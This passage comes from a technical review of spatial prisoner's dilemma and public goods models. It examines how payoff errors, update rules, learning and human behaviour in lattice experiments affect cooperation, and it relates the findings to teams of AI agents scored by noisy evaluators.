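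Perc's other explanation is that the system is close to a transition. With r only 2.5 per cent above the limit for survival, a slight change in the odds can bring cooperators back. This explains why Perc saw an effect at σ = 0.01, although 9.1 per cent is a little surprising, because that error raises the effective K by under 2 per cent, which should leave cooperators at the very edge of extinction. The difference may arise because cooperators die out slowly near the limit.

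Perc and Marhl added a third strategy, the loner, who refuses to play and collects a fixed payoff of 0.3. For r below 0.13, the shares of the three strategies settle at constant values. Above 0.13, they rise and fall in regular cycles. They set r at 0.125, just below this threshold, and introduced noise into the payoffs. The noise produced cycles even at this r, and the cycles were most regular at an intermediate σ. The average share of cooperators also peaked at an intermediate σ, though this peak was less pronounced.

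Choice noise can't produce that result in their equations, because changing K only moves the point where the shares settle, whereas payoff errors keep disturbing the shares. K and σ are therefore interchangeable for averages but not for how cooperation varies over time. In a team of agents, noisy scores could produce swings in cooperation that a model with a higher K and exact scores would miss.

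The effect is easy to see because the system is close to a transition, but that closeness doesn't determine the best noise level. It does imply that payoff noise can have little effect far from the transition, as does the effective-K account. On the square lattice, going from K = 0.1 to the best K roughly doubles the temptation that cooperators can withstand. If the same held in Perc's game, cooperators would survive up to an r of about 0.013 at the best level of payoff noise, so help would still have to be worth nearly 80 times its cost.

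### Errors that grow with the payoff

Evaluators may well make larger errors on larger scores. Zhang, Sun and Wang's *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas* has errors of this kind. Players earn a total payoff p in the weak dilemma and compare

F = (1 + αχ)p,

where χ is a random number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 and α sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.5, a payoff of 4 can appear as anything from 2 to 6.

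Each simulation ran for 200,000 steps on a 100 × 100 square lattice, with K = 0.1 and b = 1.10, and the results were averaged over 40 runs. Without noise, cooperators died out. They began to survive at an α of about 0.18, outnumbered defectors above 0.5, and filled most of the lattice at 0.75 and above. The critical temptation rose steadily with α, and cooperation never fell as α increased within the tested range. The triangular lattice gave similar results, with slightly lower critical temptations.

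A higher effective K can't explain these results. On the square lattice, cooperators don't survive above b = 1.078 at any K, but here they nearly take over at b = 1.10. Raising K in this model also generally reduced cooperation.

Unlike adding an error, multiplying a payoff by a random factor leaves a payoff of zero unchanged and distorts high payoffs most. The next table compares the standard deviation of the error in a player's total payoff at b = 1.10.

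| Player | Total payoff | Added noise, σ = 0.20 per game | Multiplied noise, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with no cooperating neighbours | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Defector with one | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cooperator with three | 3 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Defector with three | 3.30 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Defector with four | 4.40 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

Payoffs that stay at exactly zero under multiplied noise do not help cooperators. A defector next to a cooperator always earns at least b, so when the two compare payoffs, only an isolated cooperator can have zero. Added noise sometimes makes such a cooperator look successful by luck, which multiplied noise never does.

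Multiplied noise blurs high payoffs more than low ones, so at the edge of a cluster it mostly blurs the comparisons that favour defectors. Defectors there have small leads over cooperators who also earn a lot, such as 3.30 against 3. Cooperators have large leads, usually over defectors who earn little, such as 3 against 1.10.

Suppose for simplicity that players always copy whoever appears to earn more, and that the errors are fresh at every comparison. The chances of copying the player who really earns less are then:

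| Noise | Defector with 3.30 copies cooperator with 3 | Cooperator with 3 copies defector with 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Added, σ = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0004 |
| Added, σ = 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Multiplied, α = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| Multiplied, α = 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Cooperators do best when the first chance is high and the second is low. Added noise must be fairly large (σ = 0.47) to bring the first chance to 0.41. At that size, cooperators make the harmful mistake 8 per cent of the time. With multiplied noise, they make it 0.3 per cent of the time.

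The last row suggests why cooperation never began to fall. Added noise can grow until every comparison is effectively random, but multiplied noise at α = 1, the largest value that can't turn a positive payoff negative, still leaves the cooperator's large lead intact in 82 per cent of comparisons. These figures cover two kinds of neighbouring pairs and ignore the rest of the lattice, so they show only that multiplied noise could plausibly beat the limit of 1.078.

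### Noise or lasting inequality

The strong effect may have another explanation. Zhang and his co-authors do not state clearly whether each player draws a new χ at every comparison or keeps one for the whole run. If players keep the same χ, the model contains no noise in the ordinary sense, and some players get permanently inflated scores.

Zhang and colleagues liken their set-up to the model in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2007), in which the differences between players are permanent. That model scales each player's payoffs up or down by a random factor tied to its place on the grid, to represent wealth or social status. Cooperation survived even when the temptation to defect was large, in clusters around high-ranking cooperators. It did best when the factors followed a power law, which gives a few players very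 large factors.

Permanent inequality favours cooperators because neighbours copy high-ranking players, which lowers a defector's payoff but not a cooperator's. Suppose a high-ranking player's payoffs are multiplied by 1.5 and b = 1.10. If it defects among four cooperators, it scores 6.6 at first, but scores nothing once they have all copied it. If it cooperates with four cooperating neighbours, it keeps scoring 6, because the neighbours who copy it also cooperate with it. Over time, the high-ranking players that others still copy are mostly cooperators.

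This works only if neighbours differ in rank. Perc and Szolnoki found that cooperation declined as they increased the distance over which the factors were alike.

The same doubt applies to a later model in which only some players have noisy payoffs. In *Heterogeneous noise enhances spatial reciprocity*, Yao and Chen (2014) applied multiplicative noise to the payoffs of a fixed share of players on a 200 × 200 lattice, with K = 0.1. Cooperation rose steadily with both the share of noisy players and the size of their noise. At b = 1.08, again just above the limit for choice noise, cooperators could take over the whole lattice.

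In one run, Yao and Chen started with two circular groups of cooperators. The group without noise soon vanished, while the group with noise survived and spread. In other runs, noisy cooperators were in the middle of the clusters and noiseless ones were around the edge, as one would expect if some noisy players had a lasting advantage. Yao and Chen write that each noisy player is assigned "one uniformly distributed random number", which also suggests that the factors are permanent.

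Another problem is that their formula, as printed, multiplies a player's payoff by the noise alone, which would give every noiseless player a score of zero. They say the model reduces to the traditional one when the noise is zero, so they presumably meant to multiply by one plus the noise, as in the 2013 model.

Neither paper is therefore reliable evidence about an evaluator whose mistakes change from one score to the next. Running the program with factors redrawn at each comparison, and again with factors fixed, would settle the matter with little effort. *Effects of fluctuations on the evolution of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (2010) gives some reason to doubt that more noise always helps. It varied the size of the fluctuations and their scope among players, on square lattices and on small-world networks (lattices with some added long-range links). Cooperation improved when one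 of these settings was not too high and the other not too low.

### Mistaken moves

Agents can also make action errors even when the evaluator is accurate. In Tanimoto's two lattice models, action errors and payoff noise both significantly raised cooperation. Tanimoto explains both results by dividing a run into an enduring period, when defectors overrun most of the scattered cooperators, and an expanding period, when the surviving clusters of cooperators grow.

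In *Effect of agent's action error for evolution of cooperation*, Ogasawara, Tanimoto and colleagues studied mistaken moves alone. Cooperation rose as errors became more likely. Above a certain error rate, the outcome no longer depended on the initial number of cooperators.

In Perc's game, mistaken moves have a similar effect to payoff noise. Suppose each move goes wrong with probability 0.04, independently in each game, and players copy each other's intended strategies. Whether a player receives help from a given neighbour is then partly random, and the payoff from that game varies with a standard deviation of about 0.20, the same size as Perc's best payoff noise. The mistakes also shrink the average difference between having a cooperating and a defecting neighbour by 8 per cent, which raises the effective K slightly further.

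Unlike payoff noise, mistaken moves also make defectors cooperate by accident, so an experiment with error-prone agents has to distinguish the agents' intended moves from their actual moves.

Payoff noise can also harm cooperation when cooperators are already doing well. *Dependence of evolutionary cooperation on the additive noise to the enhancement level* (2017) studied the public goods game on a square lattice. In this game, players contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally. The study added random variation to that factor. A moderate amount of variation produced the most cooperation when the factor was low, but variation only reduced cooperation when the factor was high.

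The study attributes the difference to timing. Early in a run, the variation helps players with lower average payoffs survive. Later, it helps defectors break into clusters that cooperators have already formed. Choice noise also has opposite effects on cooperation on either side of b = 1. An operator whose agents already help each other reliably has no reason, based on these models, to make the evaluator noisier.

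## When the noise effect disappears in models

The noise peak on the square lattice comes from an update rule in which a random player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. A different rule, game or type of player can remove the peak, either because cooperators do well without noise or because no amount of noise can sustain cooperation.

### Copying the best neighbour

In Nowak and May's model, a player looks at all its neighbours and copies the highest earner. In the earlier example of a partial row of cooperators, each player looked at one random neighbour, and when K was near 0, the end defector's small payoff lead stopped the row from advancing.

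But the end cooperator also has a cooperating neighbour who earns 4, and the end defector has one who earns 3. If both copy their best neighbour, the cooperator keeps cooperating and the defector switches to cooperating, so the row grows every time and noise could only slow its growth.

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, measured cooperation under this rule without noise, on a 100 × 100 grid where each player has eight neighbours. The share of cooperators was 0.43 at b = 1.60, 0.21 at b = 1.65 and 0.0002 at about b = 1.67. The drop comes at b = 5/3, where cooperators stop advancing along straight borders, as calculated earlier. A 3 × 3 block of cooperators still survives above this value, because its centre earns 8 and the cooperators around the centre copy it.

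On a random graph with eight neighbours per player, cooperation declined at much lower values of b, falling from about 0.92 at b = 1.10 to 0.19 at b = 1.45. Random links helped cooperators in the Fermi-rule simulations with four neighbours but hurt them here, apparently because cooperators cannot form compact blocks. An operator who assigns permanent partners at random should therefore find out whether agents look at one neighbour's score or pick the best score among all their neighbours.

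### The timing of updates

Nowak and May also updated all players at once. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reran the model with players updating one at a time, and cooperation collapsed at a temptation payoff where it had survived simultaneous updating. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators also survive one-at-a-time updating, but at lower temptation payoffs.

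At b = 1.1, cooperators survive whether updates are simultaneous or in random order, but the patterns differ. With simultaneous updates, the lone defector described earlier keeps growing into a block of nine and shrinking back. With updates in random order, one neighbour copies the defector first, and each of the two defectors then earns 7.7. Every cooperator beside them has a neighbour who earns 8, so nobody else switches and the pair stays as it is.

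Timing can also change the effect of noise. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, studied a public goods game on a square lattice. As noise increased, cooperation could rise steadily, fall steadily, or peak or dip at intermediate noise levels. The pattern depended on how much the game multiplied contributions, whether some players spread their strategies more readily than others, and whether players updated simultaneously. An experiment in which all agents revise at the end of each round therefore needs to be compared with a simulation that uses the same timing.

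### Choosing the best reply

As described earlier, players in a well-mixed population who compare their own two moves instead of copying others cooperate more as K rises, without a peak. On a network, a donation-game player with four partners saves four times the cost of helping by defecting, whatever the partners do. It therefore cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(4 × cost / K)).

The neighbours' moves do not appear in the formula, so the network has no effect. With a cost of 1, players cooperate 2 per cent of the time at K = 1, 27 per cent at K = 4 and 48 per cent at K = 40.

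In 2009, Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez compared update rules across many games and networks. They found that a lattice has a large effect when players copy their best neighbour, a smaller one when they copy a random neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff lead, and mostly no effect when they choose the best reply.

Changing the update rule sometimes makes little difference. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* compares the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 with the proportional rule, in a model where watchful neighbours reduce the temptation to defect. Cooperation survived under qualitatively the same conditions with both rules, but the comparison does not show whether both would produce a noise peak.

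### When neighbours compete to fill a vacancy

In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published a well-known rule that cooperation is favoured if the benefit of helping, divided by its cost, exceeds the number of neighbours. "Favoured" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a player whose strategy doesn't affect its success. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost, whereas under the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 it must be more than 48 times.

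The rule requires a large population, weak selection (payoffs only slightly affect who spreads) and death-birth updating. In death-birth updating, a random player leaves and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Neighbours with higher payoffs have a better chance of filling it, and the payoff of the player who left does not count.

The order of these steps matters. Under birth-death updating, players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that when all players have the same number of neighbours, weak selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however the cooperators are arranged.

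A ring, where each player has two neighbours, shows why the update rule matters. Suppose a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

| Event at the border | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last cooperator leaves, and its two neighbours compete | 4 | 3 | Cooperator |
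| The first defector leaves, and its two neighbours compete | 1 | 0 | Cooperator |
| The last cooperator and first defector compare payoffs (Fermi rule) | 1 | 3 | Defector |

In both contests for a vacancy, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's equals the benefit minus twice the cost. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if the benefit is more than twice the cost, which matches the rule for two neighbours. Under the Fermi rule, only the two players at the border can change each other's strategies. Both receive help from one neighbour, so the benefit cancels and the defector's payoff is higher by twice the cost. The border therefore tends to move towards the cooperators at every K, and noise only slows their disappearance.

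A cooperator with k neighbours competing for a vacancy incurs k times the cost. Under weak selection, it also has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector, and so receives one extra benefit. This is why the rule includes the number of neighbours. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the approach to graphs with links of unequal strength, replacing the count of neighbours with an "effective degree".

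An operator could accidentally create something like death-birth updating by periodically resetting a random agent and giving it the instructions of one of its neighbours, usually a high-scoring one. Cooperation might then survive with much smaller benefits than the Fermi rule requires, even when scores have little influence on which neighbour is copied. Cooperation among such agents at high noise would therefore not be evidence of a noise peak.

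### Who copies whom, and how noisily

Under the Fermi rule, the chosen player may copy its neighbour. Wu and Holme also tested a version in which the chosen player may impose its strategy on the neighbour. At a noise level of K = 0.3, this version sustained less cooperation than copying did, and cooperators died out at a lower temptation to defect. On the square lattice, cooperation still peaked at an intermediate K, but cooperators survived over a narrower range of K.

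This difference is a little surprising, because copying and imposing are mathematically the same process when the program picks the player and its neighbour independently each time and everyone has the same number of neighbours. Any two neighbours are then equally likely to be picked in either order. Wu and Holme instead gave each player one turn per pass, in a shuffled order, so a player could change at most once per pass by copying, but several times if its neighbours imposed their strategies on it. This may explain the difference, although Wu and Holme attribute it to payoff differences along ragged borders.

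Whether agents copy a neighbour's strategy or impose their own on a neighbour matters more if some agents have many more neighbours than others. Agents that copy often look at a well-connected neighbour's strategy, but if agents impose their strategies instead, the well-connected agent's many neighbours often overwrite its strategy.

Noise can also nearly disappear when players copy their noise level, K, from each other. As described earlier, selection on the square lattice settles on a positive K. But in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) found that on the kagome lattice, which is made of joined triangles, selection drives K to nearly zero when b is above 1.182.

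Random changes of strategy can instead preserve the noise effect. Szolnoki and colleagues let players on the square lattice switch strategies spontaneously with a probability of 0.02. At b = 1.1, where cooperators would otherwise die out at any K, selection still favoured a K of about 0.25. The switches kept some cooperators in the population, so noise still affected players' success. Agents that occasionally try another strategy could therefore show signs of the lattice mechanism slightly outside the usual window.

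### Games in groups

Agents often share the results of a joint task instead of exchanging help in pairs. In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) tested whether the noise effect persists when agents share results in groups. Each cooperator contributes 1 to its group's pool, which is multiplied by a factor r.

With groups of two on the square lattice, cooperators followed the familiar pattern of surviving at the lowest r when K was moderate. When K was near zero or very large, they needed an r of 2. At r = 2 a contributor gets its whole contribution back, so there is no longer a dilemma.

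When the group was enlarged to a player and its four neighbours, each player belonged to five overlapping groups. The optimum at moderate noise disappeared, and cooperators needed the lowest r to survive when K was near zero. The same change occurred on the honeycomb lattice with groups of four and on a random graph with groups of five. On the triangular lattice, low noise was best for cooperation whether players interacted in pairs or in groups of seven.

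Szolnoki and his co-authors attribute this to indirect links. Two neighbours of the same player may have no direct link, but they now share a group and affect each other's payoffs. The larger groups therefore make a graph without triangles behave like one with joined triangles. An operator who maps only the messages between agents could miss these indirect links.

These results concern the lowest r at which cooperators survive, so they do not rule out a peak in the number of cooperators at higher r. Guan and colleagues found such peaks under some conditions. For an experiment with group tasks, the safer prediction is that cooperation will not need noise to survive.

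### Players who learn from their own rewards

Copying models also leave out agents that learn by trial and error. Many lattice studies now use Q-learning, in which each player keeps a table of estimated values for its moves in each situation. After each round, the player adjusts the value of the move it made, using the payoff it received and the highest value it expects in the next situation. It usually picks the move with the higher value but sometimes picks at random. In the basic version, it never sees its neighbours' payoffs.

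In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 such players on a lattice and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Each player knew how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperating cost 0.1 and gave the partner 1.1, a benefit 11 times the cost. That ratio is far too low for cooperators to survive on the four-neighbour lattice under the Fermi rule at K = 0.1, but some cooperation persisted among the learners.

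Cooperation was highest when players had about three neighbours. These players typically cooperated for 6 rounds at a stretch and defected for 15. Cooperation nearly vanished when players weighted future rewards by 0.7 or less per round instead of the usual 0.9. Players were more inclined to cooperate when more of their neighbours did.

Clustering does not seem to explain these results. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns, and cooperation also peaked at a moderate number of neighbours in a calculation that ignored players' positions. In a network with a few highly connected players, those players almost never cooperated, whereas in copying models they usually support cooperation. The study kept exploration at 1 per cent, so it did not test the effect of noise.

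Learning agents may also lack a critical temptation above which cooperation dies out. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that cooperation among its Q-learners did not fall to zero as the temptation rose. Cooperation at high temptation in an experiment may therefore result from learning instead of network reciprocity.

Two studies varied exploration, and neither found a peak like the one in copying models. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 players on a four-neighbour lattice, all using one shared neural network. The more the players explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Weng and Lee measured cooperation with learning switched off and at the same low level of randomness in every case, so the decline was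 not just a direct result of random moves.

Cooperation seems to have declined because the shared network's inputs did not include the current exploration level or the stage of training. When Weng and Lee added both, cooperation no longer declined. Teams of language-model agents may also share one model, but this problem need not arise if the model's weights stay fixed while the agents interact.

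The type of network had mixed effects. With a benefit five times the cost, cooperation fell in almost the same way on the lattice and on a random graph with four neighbours per player. On a small-world network, cooperation was low at every exploration level. The paper's abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, which does not fit the result for the random graph.

In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), players with poor reputations explore more than those with good ones. Cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate levels of baseline exploration, whereas a noise peak would make it strongest there.

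Noise in payoffs should matter less to learners, because they average over many rounds. If a player moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards each new payoff, independent errors of size σ leave an error of only about 0.23σ in the estimate. Rare but enormous errors, known as Lévy noise, are harder to average out. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Lévy noise increased cooperation by making it look more valuable to the players. Gaussian errors did not have this effect. There is therefore little reason to expect ordinary evaluator mistakes to produce a noise peak among Q-learners, although none of these studies varies payoff noise and the network together.

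### Players who retaliate

The lattice models also leave out memory of a partner's past moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy with such a memory, cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who make no errors cooperate forever. But if one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes both defect.

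If each move goes wrong with probability e, two tit-for-tat players eventually cooperate only half the time. A smaller e only delays the decline. At an error rate of 1 per cent, cooperation falls to 57 per cent by round 100.

Forgiveness can largely repair the damage. Suppose both players overlook a defection with probability g. Their long-run rate of cooperation is then

(e + (1 − 2e)g) / (1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − g)).

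| Error rate | Never forgives | Forgives 1 defection in 10 | Forgives 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 79% |

Forgiving players still cooperate less as errors become more common, so cooperation does not peak at an intermediate noise level. Forgiveness also benefits partners who always defect, because they receive help each time the player forgives them.

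In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments with occasional mistaken moves to test remedies for such errors. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat did well against strategies that had not adapted to errors, and a "contrite" version did even better against strategies that had. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, which ends the cycle quickly without inviting exploitation.

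Contrition works only if the player knows that it made a mistake, so it does not help when the partner misread a cooperative move. An evaluator's errors could cause such misreadings if an agent takes its own low score as a sign that a neighbour withheld help. Payoff noise would then start feuds, which could spread if an agent can only help all its neighbours or none.

*Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025) likewise notes that noise was harmful in early models because it led tit-for-tat players into rounds of mutual defection. But in the paper's own model, noise in how players perceive the expected punishment promotes cooperation, so the effect of an error depends on which judgement it distorts.

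### Conditions for testing the lattice prediction

Shared errors can support cooperation in another way. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* finds that random changes in the rewards of a whole population can let cooperators and defectors coexist, even when the changes are unbiased. Cooperation under shared fluctuations is therefore weak evidence for the lattice mechanism.

Ku and colleagues cite earlier copying models in which cooperation disappears when agents have too many neighbours, because cooperators can no longer form compact clusters.

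An experiment with AI agents is a fair test of the prediction only if it meets all the conditions below.

| Condition | How to check it | What the models suggest if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compare payoffs with their neighbours | Hide the neighbours' scores and see whether behaviour changes | Noise may raise or lower cooperation, but not by weakening defectors' small payoff leads |
| Agents copy the behaviour of better-scoring neighbours, looking at one at a time | Record whose behaviour each agent adopts, and which scores it saw | Copying the best of all neighbours can sustain cooperation without noise; retaliation can make errors harmful |
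| Errors are independent and unbiased | Score the same work repeatedly and compare errors across agents | Shared errors may cancel or act through another mechanism; lasting bias gives some agents undue influence |
| Agents play in pairs on a sparse, fixed graph without linked triangles | Map shared tasks as well as messages | Cooperators may survive best with almost no noise; with constantly changing random partners, they die out |
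| The temptation to defect is small, at most about 1.08 on the square lattice | Measure what agents actually gain by withholding help | Cooperators who depend on the lattice mechanism die out at every level of choice noise |

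## Experiments with people on networks

The noise peak depends on players copying neighbours who earn more. Experiments with people are the only large test of whether intelligent players do this. Volunteers at computers play for real money with a few anonymous neighbours, and usually see what each neighbour did and earned in the last round. Nobody tells them how to choose, so researchers can infer the updating rule from their moves. Researchers also use the results as a benchmark for language-model agents.

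### How noisily people copy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) set out to measure the rule people use to update their strategies. They divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds. In the other ten, players moved to random positions every round. All groups played a donation game in which helping cost 0.10 euros per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.30 euros.

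Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both kinds of group and fell at a similar rate. Stable clusters of cooperators did not form, even where neighbours were fixed.

In the early rounds, 62 per cent of choices fitted the rule of copying the highest earner in the neighbourhood, and the share grew over time. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data and found that the highest earner was almost always a defector. The figure therefore overstates how much people copy, because anyone who defects for any reason appears to be copying the highest earner. When they reassigned players to random neighbourhoods on the computer, the moves fitted the rule nearly as often, though the small difference was statistically significant.

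Players often switched moves even when all their neighbours had made the same move as they had, leaving them no one different to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28 per cent of the time, though this happened in only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors cooperated 25 per cent of the time, in about 1,400 cases. The lattice simulations described earlier that included spontaneous switching used a rate of 2 per cent.

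This much switching can hide any effect of the network. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who copied their best neighbour but also chose at random as often as the students seemed to. Cooperation was then almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or random. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the study, limits this conclusion to the time spans that experiments can cover. But Grujić, Röhl and their co-authors found no effect of the lattice in much larger simulated populations either, whether players copied the best neighbour, followed the Fermi rule or responded to their neighbours' moves.

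The students' choices also give a rough value for the choice noise K. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a Fermi curve to the chance that a player switched to the strategy of the best-earning neighbour who had played differently. Their selection intensity of 1.20 corresponds to a K of about 0.83 euros, assuming they measured payoffs in euros. Mutual cooperation paid 0.20 euros more per neighbour than mutual defection. The lattice models set this difference to 1, so K is about 4.2 on their scale.

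These students' K of 4.2 is about 13 times the best value on the square lattice, which is about 0.32. At K = 4.2, a defector who earns 1.05 copies a cooperator who earns 3 in only 61 per cent of comparisons, whereas at K = 0.32 it almost always does. Payoff noise would raise the students' effective K even further above the best value, but by the approximation given earlier, errors of σ = 0.20 would raise it by less than 1 per cent.

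### Larger networks

Groups of 16 may be too small for clusters to form. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 grid, where each had eight neighbours. The students played the weak dilemma with b = 1.43, in which a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, two cooperators earned 7 cents each, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

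The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds with neighbours that changed every round, and then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50 per cent and roughly levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent while neighbours were changing. It rose to 32 per cent when neighbours became fixed again, but soon fell back to about the same level as before.

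With eight neighbours and b = 1.43, players who copy their best neighbour should often do well by cooperating, since cooperators advance along straight borders for b up to 5/3. In simulations of that rule on a 13 × 13 grid, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting pattern, whereas among the students it settled near 20 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the students' moves matched those of their best neighbour, but this was no more than chance would produce. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they had copied the best neighbour.

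*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) used the same payoffs in a much larger experiment, with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where most players had few neighbours and some had as many as 16. Many copying models predict that this kind of network is especially good for cooperation.

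Cooperation was almost the same on both networks. It began at about 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 and then fell slowly to about 30 over 51 rounds. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than players with few.

The students then played 59 rounds with shuffled neighbours, and cooperation was lower. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who use the experiment as a benchmark for language models, report these averages for the students:

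| Network | Fixed neighbours | Shuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Heterogeneous network | 40.5% | 32.2% |

The gap of about 8 points could be a small effect of fixed neighbours. But the students always played the shuffled part second, after they had seen cooperation decline, and high cooperation in the early rounds raised the average for the first part. The Madrid results suggest that the order explains at least some of the gap.

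Low cooperation in Aragón is consistent with the Fermi model of the square lattice. The temptation there was b = 1.43, far above the limit of 1.078, so the model predicts that cooperators die out at every noise level. How the students chose their moves is more useful evidence, because the model's prediction about noise fails if players do not copy better earners at all.

### What people respond to

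In the Aragón experiment, Gracia-Lázaro and his co-authors found no link between a student's next move and the largest payoff difference visible on the student's screen, with payoffs adjusted for the number of neighbours. The number of neighbours who had just cooperated, together with the student's own last move, did predict the next move.

Conditional cooperators cooperate more when more of their neighbours have cooperated. Grujić and her colleagues in Madrid called the conditional cooperation they observed "moody" because it also depended on the player's own last move. A student who had just cooperated was more than 50 per cent likely to do so again if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. A student who had just defected was unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely when more neighbours had cooperated.

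In the last part of the Madrid experiment, 91 of the 169 students were moody conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated.

In 2014, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared three lattice experiments in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*. They found no significant evidence that participants copied their best neighbour or followed pairwise comparison rules, which include the Fermi rule. All three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation.

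This behaviour would explain why the network mattered so little. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of this prediction, and their results matched it, although the model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation.

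Conditional cooperation also makes clusters fragile. In the lattice models, a cooperator on a straight border keeps cooperating because it earns more than the defector opposite. A person in the same position may stop because the defector is taking advantage of them. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports this in an experiment where players could also move around a grid. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds as players at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

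In the lattice models, payoff noise can help cooperation by weakening the influence of defectors' small payoff leads. If people do not copy by payoff, those leads do not influence them, so noise cannot help in this way. An evaluator could then get every neighbour's score wrong without changing anyone's next move, as long as players can see what their neighbours actually did.

The spread of a behaviour between neighbours does not by itself show payoff-based copying. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that both cooperation and selfishness are contagious when people's networks are relatively fixed. Conditional cooperation would produce the same pattern, since players would be more likely to cooperate when their neighbours do.

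### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

A later experiment found that people do consider payoffs to some extent. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 participants, mostly students, play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids with four fixed neighbours each. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and four saw only the actions. A player who helped lost 1 point per neighbour and gave each neighbour 5.

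Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent whether payoffs were hidden or visible. But participants who could see payoffs were more likely to switch when a neighbour earned much more than they did. Each additional point of payoff difference raised the log-odds of switching by 0.026 when payoffs were hidden and by 0.064 when they were visible.

The 0.026 cannot reflect a response to payoffs, because those participants never saw them. Defectors usually earn more than cooperators, so a player who reacts only to moves can seem to react to payoffs. Comparing the treatments removes this problem, but Grujić and Lenaerts treated the roughly 7,200 decisions as independent. The decisions came from only nine groups whose members influenced each other, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values imply. They also mention that a big payoff gap may simply provoke a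 stronger emotional reaction.

Even if the whole effect is copying, the copying is very noisy. A slope of 0.064 per point corresponds to a K of about 16 points. This is 3.9 on the lattice scale, since mutual cooperation pays 4 points more per neighbour than mutual defection, and is close to the 4.2 from Traulsen's data. The match may be partly luck, because the fitted curve gives players a 29 per cent chance of switching when payoffs are equal, whereas a Fermi rule gives 50 per cent.

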